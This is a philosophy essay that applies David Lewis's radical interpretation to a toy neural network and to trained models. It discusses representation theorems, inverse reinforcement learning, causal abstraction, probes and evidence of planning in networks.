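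For the door network, a world can be a position of the coin, a setting of the lamps and an act. There are then 2 × 4 × 3 = 24 worlds in 12 cells, and the two worlds in a cell differ only in where the coin is. In the cell where both lamps point right and the device goes right, the coin-seeking reading gives the world with the coin on the right eight times the credence of the other world, and utilities of 1 and 0 respectively. Swapping both the credences and the utilities gives the world with the coin on the left eight times the credence and the utility of 1. The expected utility is 8/9 either way. Making the swap in all 12 cells turns a belief that the lamps are correct 4/5 and 2/3 of the time into a belief that they are correct 1/5 and 1/3 of the time, and a desire for the coin into a desire for the empty door. This is the reversed reading, and any test of the network's behavior that counts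 against it counts equally against the coin-seeking one.

This swap works because the network never receives the coin's position. If an engineer added an input that shows what is behind an opened door, the two worlds in the cell above would give the network different evidence, so they would no longer be equivalent. Other swaps would still work, such as one between worlds that differ in what happens to the coin after the last input.

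Elliott (2021), in *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation*, uses a numerical example to show that Lewis's argument covers more than rearrangements. In a cell of three worlds, credences of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 with utilities of 3, 6 and 9 give a credence-weighted average utility of 7. Credences of 0.3, 0.3 and 0 with utilities of 7, 7 and 5 give the same average, so the two interpretations fit equally well.

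Elliott then considers an interpreter who assigns credences to one inner state and utilities to another, instead of interpreting the total state as a unit. The interpreter could consider how each credence state would behave if combined with the other interpretation's utilities. In the example, one mixture averages 6 and the other 4.5, so the credences play different roles after all. But this method can't distinguish an interpretation from a rearrangement of it. The device would go left when both lamps point right if it had either coin-seeking credences and reversed utilities or reversed credences and coin-seeking utilities.

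Elliott also considers the assumption that U never changes, which Lewis listed among his dire simplifications. Suppose someone comes to care more about Karl only if she is confident that she and Karl love each other. Two interpretations that differ about her confidence could then predict different choices later, even if they predict the same choices now. Elliott doubts that people's values change systematically enough to remove the problem. The door network's weights are fixed, so this method can't distinguish between interpretations of it.

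### Representation theorems

These results may seem to conflict with the representation theorems of decision theory. Frank Ramsey and Leonard Savage each proved that if a person's preferences satisfy certain axioms, exactly one credence function and one utility function (apart from the choice of zero and unit) generate those preferences by expected utility. A typical axiom is that anyone who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. If the interpreter could read preferences off choices, the theorems would seem to determine C and U.

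Ethan Bolker's theorem for Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, the version that Lewis's argument uses, is weaker because it allows different credences to fit the same preferences. Suppose one person gives good days a credence of 1/2 and a desirability of 1, and bad days a credence of 1/2 and a desirability of −1. A second person gives good days a credence of 3/4 and a desirability of 2/3, and bad days a credence of 1/4 and a desirability of −2. For both people, credence times desirability is 1/2 for good days and −1/2 for bad days. The second person gives the good-day part of any proposition 1.5 times the credence the first person does, and the bad-day part half. Both people still rank all propositions in the same order.

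| Chance of a good day if the proposition is true, first person | Desirability, first person | Chance of a good day, second person | Desirability, second person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3/4 | 0.5 | 9/10 | 0.4 |
| 1/2 | 0 | 3/4 | 0 |
| 1/4 | −0.5 | 1/2 | −0.67 |

In general, if the first person gives a proposition desirability u, the second gives it u / (1 + u/2). This increases with u, so the two people rank all propositions in the same order. Even a complete list of someone's preferences would therefore not show whether they think good days are as likely as bad ones or three times as likely.

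Behavior also reveals far less than a complete list of preferences. The theorems require facts about what someone would choose given different options, while Lewis's formula uses only what they would do after different evidence. For example, the door network goes right after both lamps point right, which shows that it ranks Right first, but not whether it ranks Stay or Left second. To learn that from its response to evidence, an interpreter would need evidence with exactly the content "I will go left or stay." Elliott points out that evidence consists of sights and sounds, and no stream of them has that content. The door network's four possible pieces of evidence are all about lamps.

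An engineer can change a network's options by excluding Stay when the program compares the scores. With lamp a pointing right and lamp b pointing left, the highest remaining score is −1, for Right. A person, like Karl on his bicycle, would choose differently only after learning that the option was gone. The network's act changes even though its hidden unit and scores stay the same. Because the network has received no evidence that staying is impossible, it is doubtful that the new act shows what it would choose in the ordinary sense.

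Even if the interpreter accepts this test as showing what the network prefers, more than one reading still fits. The test would rule out the reading on which lamp b is more reliable, because that reading ranks Left above Right here. The lamp-following reading would survive because it ranks the two doors equally. The reversed reading would also survive, since it gives every act the same expected utility as the coin-seeking one, whichever options the engineer removes.

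### An objection to Lewis and a reply

In *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that no existing theorem can support the project they ascribe to Lewis. They claim each theorem either leaves the interpretation open, requires conditions that no real person meets, or uses information that the physical facts don't contain.

Jeffrey's theory leaves the interpretation open. Suppose Karla, their version of Karl, hopes for a successful career. She considers the proposition that she has a successful career and it snows in London in a certain month, and the proposition that she has a successful career and it snows in Copenhagen that month. Karla may find the Copenhagen proposition more likely, but her preferences also fit credences that make the London one more likely. They note that her preferences do fix how her credences rank propositions if, for every proposition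 she considers, there is another that she prefers to it. But they doubt that people's preferences are like this and think that having beliefs shouldn't require it.

Savage's theory gives a unique answer, but its requirement is too strong. The agent must have preferences over every possible assignment of outcomes to states of the world. With two positions of the coin and three outcomes (coin, empty door, staying), there are nine such assignments, and the door network can carry out only three of them. Staying has the same outcome wherever the coin is, but no act finds the coin in both positions. Haim Gaifman and Yang Liu reduced Savage's requirement to two acts with constant outcomes, but Hattiangadi and Stefánsson think even this is too strong. If Karla thinks a meteorite might wipe out humanity, one of her acts would need to have the same outcome whether or not it does.

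Two other repairs bring in mental facts. James Joyce adds comparisons of confidence as a basic ingredient that preferences don't determine. An interpreter who starts from physical facts can't know these comparisons. Richard Bradley adds preferences between conditionals, such as "if it's chicken, there will be white wine" and "if it's beef, there will be beer." An interpreter can offer Karla chicken with white wine or beef with beer, but no choice between dishes reveals which conditional she would rather have true.

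Elliott denies that Lewis recovers beliefs and desires from preferences alone. He also replies in *Radical Misinterpretation* that the axioms of a representation theorem are sufficient for its conclusion, but most of them are not necessary for maximizing expected utility. Even an interpreter who took Karl to be perfectly rational would therefore have no reason to require him to satisfy them all.

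The two sides agree that behavior settles little. In his 2021 paper, Elliott concludes that it leaves even more open than Lewis thought, because choices don't fix preferences among the propositions about evidence and behavior either. They disagree about whether other constraints can settle the rest. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson think Charity can't, because the interpreter would first have to know what Karla's evidence means to her and what she believed beforehand. Elliott would settle evidence, beliefs and options together. That is a reasonable answer for a person, whose many states constrain one another, but a much weaker one for the door network, where the only evidence is a single pair of lamps and only one act follows it.

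Hattiangadi and Stefánsson also mention J. Robert G. Williams's "bubble" interpretations, which assign a person very little credence in anything outside his immediate surroundings and no interest in it. The lamp-following reading likewise assigns the network no interest in anything beyond the lamps and the device. This kind of interpretation is absurd for Karl, but it may well be the most natural of the three for a network whose only inputs are two lamps.

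### Is rationalization empty?

Piper makes a more basic objection in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*. She argues that Charity and Rationalization are "trivially confirmed" by anything Karl does, so they add nothing to the physical data. If we treat all behavior as maximizing utility, we have to invent unknown final desires for even apparently irrational acts to serve.

The door network allows an exact test of this charge. Its three acts and four inputs give 3⁴ = 81 possible input–output functions. For any of them, an interpreter can set U to 1 in worlds where the device does what the function lists for those lamps, and 0 elsewhere. Each listed act is then the best one, so fit excludes none of the 81. Fit still excludes none if U must depend only on whether the device finds the coin, finds an empty door or stays, with the coin better than an empty door, because C can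 connect lamps and coin in any way. For example, if the device goes left when both lamps point right, the interpreter can make C certain that the coin is then on the left.

Restricting C changes the result. Suppose the coin is equally likely to be behind either door, and each lamp has a fixed reliability with independent errors. Reversing both lamps then inverts the odds. If going right is the only best act for one setting of the lamps, going left must be the only best act for the opposite setting. So the best acts for one setting from each opposite pair determine the best acts for the other two settings. If no acts tie for best, only 3 × 3 = 9 of the 81 functions fit. The door network computes one of those nine, but a network that went right whenever the lamps agreed would not.

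Piper is therefore right about expected utility maximization on its own, but the principle does rule out some behavior once there are limits on what the subject may believe and want. Those limits account for nearly everything that is ruled out, and they come from the interpreter's view of what is reasonable. This supports her other complaint, that charity makes Karl too much like his interpreters. That complaint may be more serious for a network than for a foreigner, because nobody knows beforehand which human presumptions a network shares.

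### Learning rewards from behavior

Computer scientists face a similar problem in *inverse reinforcement learning*, where a program infers an agent's goals from its policy, the rule for what it does in each situation. The program looks for a reward function, the counterpart of U, that would make the policy optimal. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000) pointed out that a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal. The paper therefore added preferences for small rewards and for rewards that make the observed actions beat the alternatives by a wide margin. With utilities between 0 and 1, the preference for a wide margin would favor the lamp-following reading of the door network, where the winning act leads by 1 when the lamps agree, over the coin-seeking reading, where it leads by 0.14. That preference is useful for picking an answer,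 but it isn't evidence about what the network wants.

Inverse reinforcement learning usually takes the agent's beliefs as given by assuming that the agent knows how its environment works, so the only unknown is the reward. In the door network, this would mean fixing the lamps at 4/5 and 2/3, which rules out the reversed reading by assumption. Even so, the utility of staying could be anywhere from 2/3 to 8/9.

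Joar Skalse, Matthew Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2023), worked out how far several kinds of data, including demonstrations and comparisons between courses of action, narrow down the reward function. Even unlimited data often leaves many reward functions that fit equally well. How much this matters depends on what the reward function is used for. Whether staying has a utility of 0.7 or 0.85 makes no difference to the act on any of the four inputs. But in a room with better lamps, where the credence in one door was 0.8, the device should open that door if staying is worth 0.7 and stay if staying is worth 0.85.

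Haoyang Cao, Samuel Cohen and Lukasz Szpruch showed in *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that observing the same agent in sufficiently different environments can determine its reward up to a constant. Their result applies to agents that choose partly at random, following a specific rule that makes better actions more likely. Skalse and Alessandro Abate's later *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also covers the errors that arise when an agent doesn't choose the way the program inferring its reward assumes.

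More environments help because the agent's beliefs are fixed. If the interpreter also has to infer C, the permutation proof still applies to the cells that new environments add. Lewis's problem is therefore harder than the usual form of inverse reinforcement learning, and results about recovering rewards don't carry over to it.

### What a network's options are

All these calculations are based on the assumption that Right, Left and Stay are the door network's options, but its input–output function doesn't establish that. Elliott reports that Lewis later counted as options the most specific things an agent can make true at will. "At will" cannot mean "physically possible in the circumstances", because the door network can produce only one output given its weights and an input, so it would never have more than one option.

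Another approach is to use C to determine which acts are options. Elliott (2021) suggests, as a minimal condition, that an act is an option only if the agent gives it a credence above zero. Behavior barely constrains those credences, because the credence in an act cancels out of its expected utility. A reading that gives going left a credence of 1/3 fits exactly as well as one that gives it 1/1000. If the credence is zero, going left is not an option, and its utility no longer matters.

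The extreme case is Williams's option-fatalist. If the network is an option-fatalist, it gives zero credence to every act except the one it performs, so every utility function fits its behavior. Elliott's answer relied partly on the evidence an agent gathers over a normal life, but the door network's only evidence is the direction of two lamps, which bears on where the coin is but not on what the device can do. So only a presumption about the network's initial credences could rule out the fatalist reading.

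Which pairs fit also depends on how finely the options are described. Suppose the only options are opening a door and staying. When both lamps point right, opening a door has an expected utility of 8/9 if the door is the right-hand one and 1/9 if it is the left-hand one. The coin-seeking reading then fits only if C gives at least 23/28, or about 0.82, to the right-hand door, given that the device opens one. Whether the reading fits now depends on the network's credences about its own acts, which made no difference before.

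The interpretation of a language model can depend on what counts as an option. At each step, the model outputs a probability for every piece of text in its vocabulary, and a separate program usually draws one piece at random with those probabilities. Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and "no" 0.3. If the options are the pieces of text, the same state sometimes leads to "yes" and sometimes to "no." Both must then be best by Lewis's formula, so the model is indifferent between them, even though it produces "yes" more than twice as often.

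If the option is instead the list of probabilities, and U depends only on which word comes out, the expected utility of the list is 0.7 times the utility of "yes" plus 0.3 times the utility of "no." Putting all the probability on the better word would raise the expected utility unless the two words were equally good, so the model is again indifferent between them.

U could also depend on the probabilities themselves. Suppose U scores the list by the logarithm of the probability it gives to the word that actually comes next in some text. A model with a credence of 0.7 that this word is "yes" then gets the highest expected score by outputting 0.7 and 0.3. On this reading, the model is forecasting the next word and has no preference for saying either one.

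## What the weights and activations add

The coin-seeking, reversed and lamp-following readings all fit the door network's behavior, and so do many others. The physical facts also include the activation of its hidden unit, h = 2a + b, and the lamps affect the act only through this unit. If h encodes the network's credence about the coin, an interpreter who decodes it could reject readings that fit the behavior but not the decoded credence, though it is hard to decide which ways of decoding h to allow.

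### Reading the hidden unit as a credence

The obvious quantity to look for is the *log-odds*, the logarithm of the odds that the coin is on the right. Independent pieces of evidence multiply the odds, so their log-odds add, and a unit also adds its inputs. On the coin-seeking reading, lamp a contributes odds of 4 to 1 and lamp b odds of 2 to 1. The logarithm of 4 is twice the logarithm of 2, and h gives lamp a twice the weight of lamp b, so the log-odds equal h × ln 2. When both lamps point right, h is 3 and the odds are 2³, or 8 to 1.

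If an interpreter requires the log-odds to be a fixed multiple of h, lamp a must shift them twice as much as lamp b. This excludes readings on which lamp b counts as much as lamp a or more. But nothing fixes the multiple. With ln 3 instead of ln 2, lamp a contributes odds of 9 to 1 and lamp b 3 to 1, so the network takes the lamps to be correct 9/10 and 3/4 of the time. The multiple could also be negative. With −ln 2, the network takes the lamps to be misleading and wants the empty door, which is the reversed reading.

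Given a scale for the log-odds, the weights also determine how much staying must be worth. The score for Right is h − 2 and the score for Stay is 0, so the door network goes right exactly when h is above 2. An engineer can confirm this by setting h directly. If the log-odds are h × ln 2, the switch comes at odds of 4 to 1, a credence of 0.8, so staying must be worth 0.8. This rules out 0.75, the value that fitted all four lamp settings. With h set to 1.8, the credence would be 0.78, and a network that valued staying at 0.75 would go right, but the door network stays. If the log-odds are h × ln 3, staying must be worth 0.9.

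Lewis's formula for fit doesn't require this extra match. It concerns the states that evidence would produce, and the lamps can only produce h = 3, 1, −1 or −3. P still includes facts about other values, such as what the network would do if an engineer set h to 1.8. Using these facts means treating h = 1.8 as a state of belief that never arises, and someone could object that it is a malfunction instead.

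The word "linear" also leaves the scale unspecified. Suppose the credence, rather than its log-odds, is linear in h and equals 1/2 + h/8, and staying is worth 0.75. Each act's score is then exactly eight times the amount by which its expected utility exceeds that of staying. For example, when both lamps point right, going right has an expected utility of 7/8, which exceeds 0.75 by 1/8, and its score is 1. The log-odds reading gets the order of the scores right but not their sizes. However, the new reading fails if the engineer sets h to 5, because the credence would be more than 1.

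If the interpreter also allows nonlinear codes, an interpretation on which the lamps are equally reliable becomes possible again. If both are correct 4/5 of the time, the odds are 16 to 1 when they agree and even when they disagree, so the log-odds must be 0 at h = 1 and h = −1, and ln 16 at h = 3. These values fit a function that is flat between −1 and 1 and changes by ln 4 for each unit beyond that range. The function gives odds of 4 to 1 at h = 2, so if staying is worth 0.8, it matches the act at every value of h the engineer could set.

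| Code for the credence that the coin is on the right | Lamp a correct | Lamp b correct | Credence when both point right | Credence when only a points right | Utility of staying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds = h × ln 2 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Log-odds = h × ln 3 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Log-odds = −h × ln 2, with a desire for the empty door | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
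| Credence = 1/2 + h/8 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Log-odds flat between −1 and 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

If every function of h is an acceptable code, decoding h doesn't narrow down the network's credences. The four lamp settings give four different values of h, so the interpreter can attach any four credences to them, just as when only the inputs and acts were known. Because of this one-to-one match, h is as good a record of the lamps as it is an estimate of the coin's position, so the lamp-following reading is still possible. An interpreter who asks how h encodes a credence about the coin has already assumed that the network has one.

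Chalmers sorts theories of mental content by two kinds of principle. According to *information* principles, a state represents what it correlates with under relevant conditions, and according to *use* principles, what it represents depends on what it goes on to cause. Use principles don't distinguish the coin-seeking reading from the reversed one, because h = 3 makes the device go right on both. Information principles favor the coin-seeking reading if the coin is usually where the lamps point. On the reversed reading, the network then has a false opinion about the lamps. But Lewis allows subjects to have false opinions, so for him the correlation counts against the reversed reading only if a subject with this history ought to have learned it. Whether it ought to have is a question about charity, which the value of h alone doesn't settle.

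### Putnam's rock

Philosophers discussed the problem of overly permissive codes long before anyone applied it to trained networks. Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) argued that if a physical system computes whatever one can map its states onto, nearly everything computes nearly anything. For example, a rock might pass through three slightly different states as it warms up in the morning. If we label those states "both lamps point right", "h = 3" and "Right", the rock has gone through the door network's computation for one input.

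One reply is that the rock has no connection to any lamps, so it would not have ended up in a "Left" state if the lamps had pointed left. Chalmers showed in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that this reply is not enough if the computation takes no input and passes through single, unstructured states, because a rock that contains a clock and something like a dial can satisfy the counterfactuals. He therefore required computational states to have several parts, each corresponding to a distinct part of the physical system, with the same causal pattern among the physical parts as among the computational ones.

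Neural networks have inputs, parts and a rich set of counterfactuals, but these may not protect them from this argument. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) point out that the requirement leaves open which mappings between the parts are admissible. Their account makes this choice explicit, and recent results about networks depend on it.

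### How causal abstraction works

Causal abstraction is a way of testing whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) develops the general theory, with the aim of avoiding "just-so" stories that have nothing to do with a model's internal workings. It treats both the network and the algorithm as causal models, which are sets of variables with a rule for how each depends on others. The algorithm abstracts the network if intervening on the network and then translating the result into the algorithm's variables always gives the same answer as translating the intervention and performing it on the algorithm.

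Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a task in which a subject sees two pairs of objects and judges whether the pairs are alike, meaning both matched or both mismatched. A pair of circles and a pair of squares are alike because both are matched. The proposed algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the results. In their hand-built network, each object is a number, and two hidden units handle the first pair. One computes x₁ − x₂ and the other x₂ − x₁, and both replace negative results with zero. The units have equal values exactly when the objects match, so together they are a candidate for the algorithm's "first pair matches" variable.

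The test is an *interchange intervention*, which works as follows:

1. Run the network on a base input, for example (1, 1, 1, 0). The first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is no.
2. Run it on a source input whose first pair doesn't match, such as (0, 1, 1, 1), and record the two hidden units. They are 0 and 1.
3. Run the base input again, but replace the two units with the recorded values and let the rest of the computation continue.
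4. Make the same swap in the algorithm, by changing "first pair matches" from true to false. Both pairs now count as mismatched, so the algorithm's answer becomes yes.
5. Check whether the network's answer has also become yes.

Researchers repeat this swap for many pairs of inputs. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the proportion of swaps in which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

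A variable in a trained network rarely occupies a neat set of units, so Geiger and others use an *alignment map*, an invertible function that converts a layer's activations into new coordinates. They swap some of the new coordinates and convert the result back. In a network that had learned the matching task by itself, they found no set of units that worked, but a rotation of the activations did. This procedure answers Putnam in practice only if the map is limited in some way. In the door network, allowing h × ln 2 but not the flat function is one such limit.

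### A theorem about unlimited maps

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a limit the test is nearly empty. Their theorem makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as strings of text can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
- Every layer has activations that would lead to each possible output.
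- The network has enough units, in the right order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
- The network gives the correct answers.

Given these, any algorithm for the task is an abstraction of any network that performs it, provided that researchers swap only values that actual inputs (or earlier swaps) produce. The reason is similar to the one for h. If a layer's activations determine the whole input, a sufficiently complicated map can recover the input, compute the algorithm's output after the swap, and choose activations that lead to that output.

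A proof that a map exists doesn't show that anyone could find it, so Sutter and colleagues also trained maps of increasing complexity. They started with a small network that had learned the matching task. With linear maps, accuracy fell substantially in the third layer, where the network seemed to stop keeping the intermediate results separate. With a nonlinear map, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer. The nonlinear map also reached over 80% on an untrained network with random weights. One proposed algorithm, which copies the first object and then computes the answer, stayed at around 50% with every map. Sutter and colleagues think their nonlinear map was too small to fit it.

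They then tested language models from the Pythia family, which have between 31 and 410 million weights. The task was to finish sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The proposed algorithm determines the order of the names and then picks the person who isn't giving. Only the models with 160 and 410 million weights learned the task, but nonlinear maps aligned the algorithm with models of every size, and the alignment was perfect even for randomly initialized ones. The largest model began to learn the task around training step 3,000. An eight-layer nonlinear map gave nearly perfect accuracy from the start of training, while the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly along with the model's performance.

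These results give good reason to doubt that high interchange accuracy alone shows what steps a network takes. A randomly initialized model has no procedure for identifying who received the mango, so the procedure must come from the map.

### Limits on the maps

The simplest reply is to allow only linear maps. Sutter and colleagues accept this for anyone who has reason to think the features are linearly encoded, but there is evidence that some features are not. Róbert Csordás and colleagues, for example, trained small recurrent networks to repeat sequences of symbols and found that the networks stored a symbol's identity in the direction of a pattern and its position in the pattern's magnitude. Linear maps can also produce false positives. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows experimentally that rotations and other linear maps can fit spurious features. In one experiment, a map could use a neuron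 with no causal role in the model to make the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether the verb is plural.

A better reply is to require that a map work on inputs it was not fitted to. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, accuracy was low, so the map had probably memorized facts about particular names. Geiger and colleagues likewise think the question of which maps are admissible is best studied together with generalization and prediction. This test lets an interpreter of a language model exclude rival maps, but it doesn't help with the door network, which has only four possible inputs, so fitting a map to all of them leaves none to test it on. The engineer could test on values of h that no input produces, but the flat function passes that test too.

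Geiger and colleagues raise a different difficulty for anyone who prefers the reading that fits best. They require that a state that represents something be able to misrepresent it. Suppose a network makes one mistake in the matching task, treating a certain mismatched pair as matched. An algorithm with the same mistake describes the network perfectly, while the correct algorithm describes it almost perfectly. If we choose the perfect description, the network never had a false belief about that pair, because its state stands for "matched, or this particular mismatched pair". To count the output as a mistake, we have to prefer a slightly worse fit. They suggest we might do so because the simpler, correct algorithm is more useful for prediction, or because a larger system treats the odd output as an error to correct.

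### Counting the rival explanations

Other researchers have counted how many explanations pass the usual tests when the network is small enough to search. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks to compute simple logical functions such as XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Their example network had two hidden layers of three units.

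They first looked for *circuits*, parts of the network that still compute XOR when everything else is removed, and then asked which logic gate each unit could be computing. They found 85 circuits that made no errors, with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or about 45,500 in all. In a second search, they started from two candidate algorithms and used interchange interventions to look for places in the network that matched the algorithms' intermediate steps. They found 159 perfect matches, with some for each algorithm.

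As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. The true numbers are higher because the search skipped the larger circuits. In a much bigger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, a search of the last few layers alone found 3,209 valid circuits.

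*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that a network and a higher-level model can be aligned in more than one way. *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* warns that several sets of attitudes may fit a system's "behaviour and internal organisation" equally well. The multiple alignments give some experimental support to the part about internal organization, but only for the simpler question of which algorithm a network runs.

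Most of these rivals would not be a problem for Lewis. Two circuits that compute XOR through different gates divide the work differently, but he assigns C and U to the subject's total state without assuming that it divides in any particular way. Many of Méloux's explanations could therefore be compatible with a single interpretation, as two ways of parsing Karl's sentences can be compatible with the same truth conditions. The readings of h are a more serious problem because they differ on what the network expects and wants.

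Méloux and colleagues consider the possibility that several explanations are acceptable as long as each predicts and helps control the network. That is reasonable if the aim is to fix or steer a network, but it doesn't answer Lewis, who asked what makes one interpretation of Karl correct. They also trained networks with hidden layers of three units on several logical functions at once. The number of explanations fell significantly as the number of functions rose from one to four, with no clear change beyond that. A unit that contributes to several outputs has to satisfy several constraints. The result is encouraging for Lewis because it supports the idea that subjects with richer lives leave fewer interpretations open, although even these networks had many left.

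### Beliefs inside trained networks

A larger network's activations can at least show what information it keeps and whether it uses that information. The usual tool is a *probe*, a small separate program that learns to predict some fact from the activations. The classic case is Othello-GPT, which Goldstein and Levinstein describe in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026). Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a language model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without the rules or any picture of the board, and it learned to produce legal moves. Probes could then predict from its activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%.

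A probe can find information that the network never uses. Li and colleagues therefore changed the activations so that the probe would report a white disc on a square instead of a black one. The model then chose moves that suited the altered board. This satisfies both of Chalmers's principles, since the activations correlate with the board and guide the moves.

Those probes were nonlinear, which raises the same worry as the alignment maps. Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg (2023) showed that linear probes also work when trained to detect whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, rather than whether it is black. The answers to these two questions match on alternate turns and are opposite on the others, so anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one answer into the other. Whether information counts as linearly encoded therefore depends on how the researcher describes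 it, as it did when h was linear in one scale for credence and nonlinear in another.

Probes for single squares are a long way from an interpretation of the whole model. Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein proposed four conditions for a belief-like representation in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024):

- *Accuracy:* it is generally correct on matters where the model should know the answer.
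- *Coherence:* it respects logical relations, for example by not treating a statement and its negation as both likely.
- *Uniformity:* the same kind of representation works across different subjects.
- *Use:* the model relies on it in producing its outputs.

In Othello-GPT the board representation does well on accuracy and use, but uniformity can barely be tested because the model deals with only one subject. The same is true of h. If the lamps were reliable, accuracy would count against the reversed reading, so this condition serves part of the purpose of Lewis's principle of charity.

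Kevin Meng and colleagues (2022) located activations in a larger language model that were crucial for completing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and adjusted the weights there until the model produced "Rome". The edited model even recommended going to Rome to see the tower. But Chalmers reports that later tests found the edit did not work in reverse, so "Rome has a tower called" did not lead to "The Eiffel Tower". One would expect a coherent change in belief about the tower's location to show up in both directions. Jiahai Feng and colleagues (2024) had more success in finding propositional structure. Their probes first detect a name and a country, then check whether the model has bound the two together, and so recover propositions such as that Greg lives in Italy.

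Goldstein and Levinstein compare language models with five conditions from philosophical theories and conclude that the models have robust internal representations. They are less sure that the models have stable dispositions to act, which they think belief and desire also require. Their best evidence for such dispositions comes from how models behave in games, and they call it inconclusive.

### Plans and goals

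Evidence about goals is harder to find, because a probe can detect that a network represents something without showing whether the network expects it or wants it. Some of the best evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Planning helps because a careless push can make a level impossible to finish. Thomas Bush and colleagues, in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), studied a network that had learned the game by trial and error, with no built-in planning procedure.

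The researchers trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which a box would next leave it. The probes revealed whole routes in the activations before the network had made the moves, and the routes developed as it did more processing. In levels that offered a short path and a long one, adding the pattern for a different route to the activations could make the network take the long path, so the plan influenced the moves. Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) partly reverse-engineered a similar network, with about 1.3 million weights, and found that the strength of these activations helps determine which of several competing routes survives.

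In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic report a related result for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model. Before the model began the second line of a couplet, which had to rhyme with "grab it", its activations already included patterns for "rabbit" and "habit". When the researchers suppressed the pattern for "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead.

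These plans resemble intentions as described by Lewis's principles of fit, because the planned Sokoban routes typically produce the corresponding moves. They are also evidence against interpreting the network as caring about each move separately, since an early move depends on a representation of later ones. But they don't show what the network ultimately wants. If finishing the puzzle is the only way to end the level, a network that wants the boxes on the marked squares would make the same plans as one that wants the level to end.

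The door network shows why looking inside doesn't easily separate desires from beliefs. Suppose an engineer changes the numbers in the scores so that the device goes right only when h is above 2.5. If the log-odds are still h × ln 2, the network now values staying at 0.85 instead of 0.8. But one could equally say that it still values staying at 0.8 and has become less confident in the lamps, with a multiple of about 0.55 instead of 0.69. One threshold has changed, and nothing in the network identifies that as a change in belief or a change in desire.

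### Whether common sense can use these facts

Lewis would let an interpreter use any of these discoveries as data, since P includes them all, but the constraints determine what the interpreter can conclude from them. Probes and interchange interventions help find the states that occupy the common-sense roles of belief and desire. They can show that the board representation in Othello-GPT, or the routes in the Sokoban network, have the right sort of causes and effects. In the door network, the interpreter has already found the relevant state, h. Every reading on which the lamps inform the network about the coin makes h the state that changes with the evidence, so the interpreter cannot learn what the network believes by finding h.

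Inner facts can still narrow down contents by revealing more of a state's causal role. The conclusion that staying is worth 0.8 if the log-odds are h × ln 2 required only facts about what different values of h would cause, together with the platitude that people do what they think best. Common sense may also support a weak limit on codes. Most people would probably agree that someone whose confidence grows gradually from mild to strong must pass through the degrees in between. A code in which the credence rises, falls and rises again as h increases would violate this. If both lamps are correct more than half the time, lamp b can be the more reliable one only under such a code. The limit would still allow the flat function, a code with ln 3 in place of ln 2, and the reversed reading.

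It is implausible that common sense requires credences to be linear in anything, so Lewis could not adopt linearity as a constraint. His preference for eligible contents does not obviously help either. In a passage that Elliott quotes, Lewis says that this constraint concerns the content, "not the thinker, and not any channels between the two", whereas a rule about how activations may encode credences concerns a channel. Also, the surviving readings of h all concern the same coin, doors and lamps, and differ over how far to trust the lamps and whether the coin is worth having.

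## Charity toward a network's beliefs and desires

An engineer who knows every weight and activation in the door network can still interpret it as trusting the lamps and wanting the coin, as distrusting the lamps and wanting the empty door, or as caring only about going where the lamps point. Lewis's principle of Charity applies to all three interpretations, because it concerns what a subject in Karl's position ought to believe and want.

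### The crude principle and the improved one

Under the crude version of Charity, we attribute our own beliefs and desires to the network wherever we can. Suppose we stand behind the doors and see the coin on the left while both lamps point right. Crude Charity favors attributing to the network our belief that the coin is on the left. Since the device opens the right-hand door, we would have to say that the network wants the empty one. If the coin were on the right and the lamps still pointed right, we would say that the network wants the coin. The desires we attribute would change with the coin's position, even though that position makes no difference to the network's input.

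The improved version assumes that Karl shares only our inductive method and our basic values (what we want for its own sake), and it takes account of the subject's evidence. If the lamps have usually been accurate, the network should expect the coin on the right, and we would have made the same mistake.

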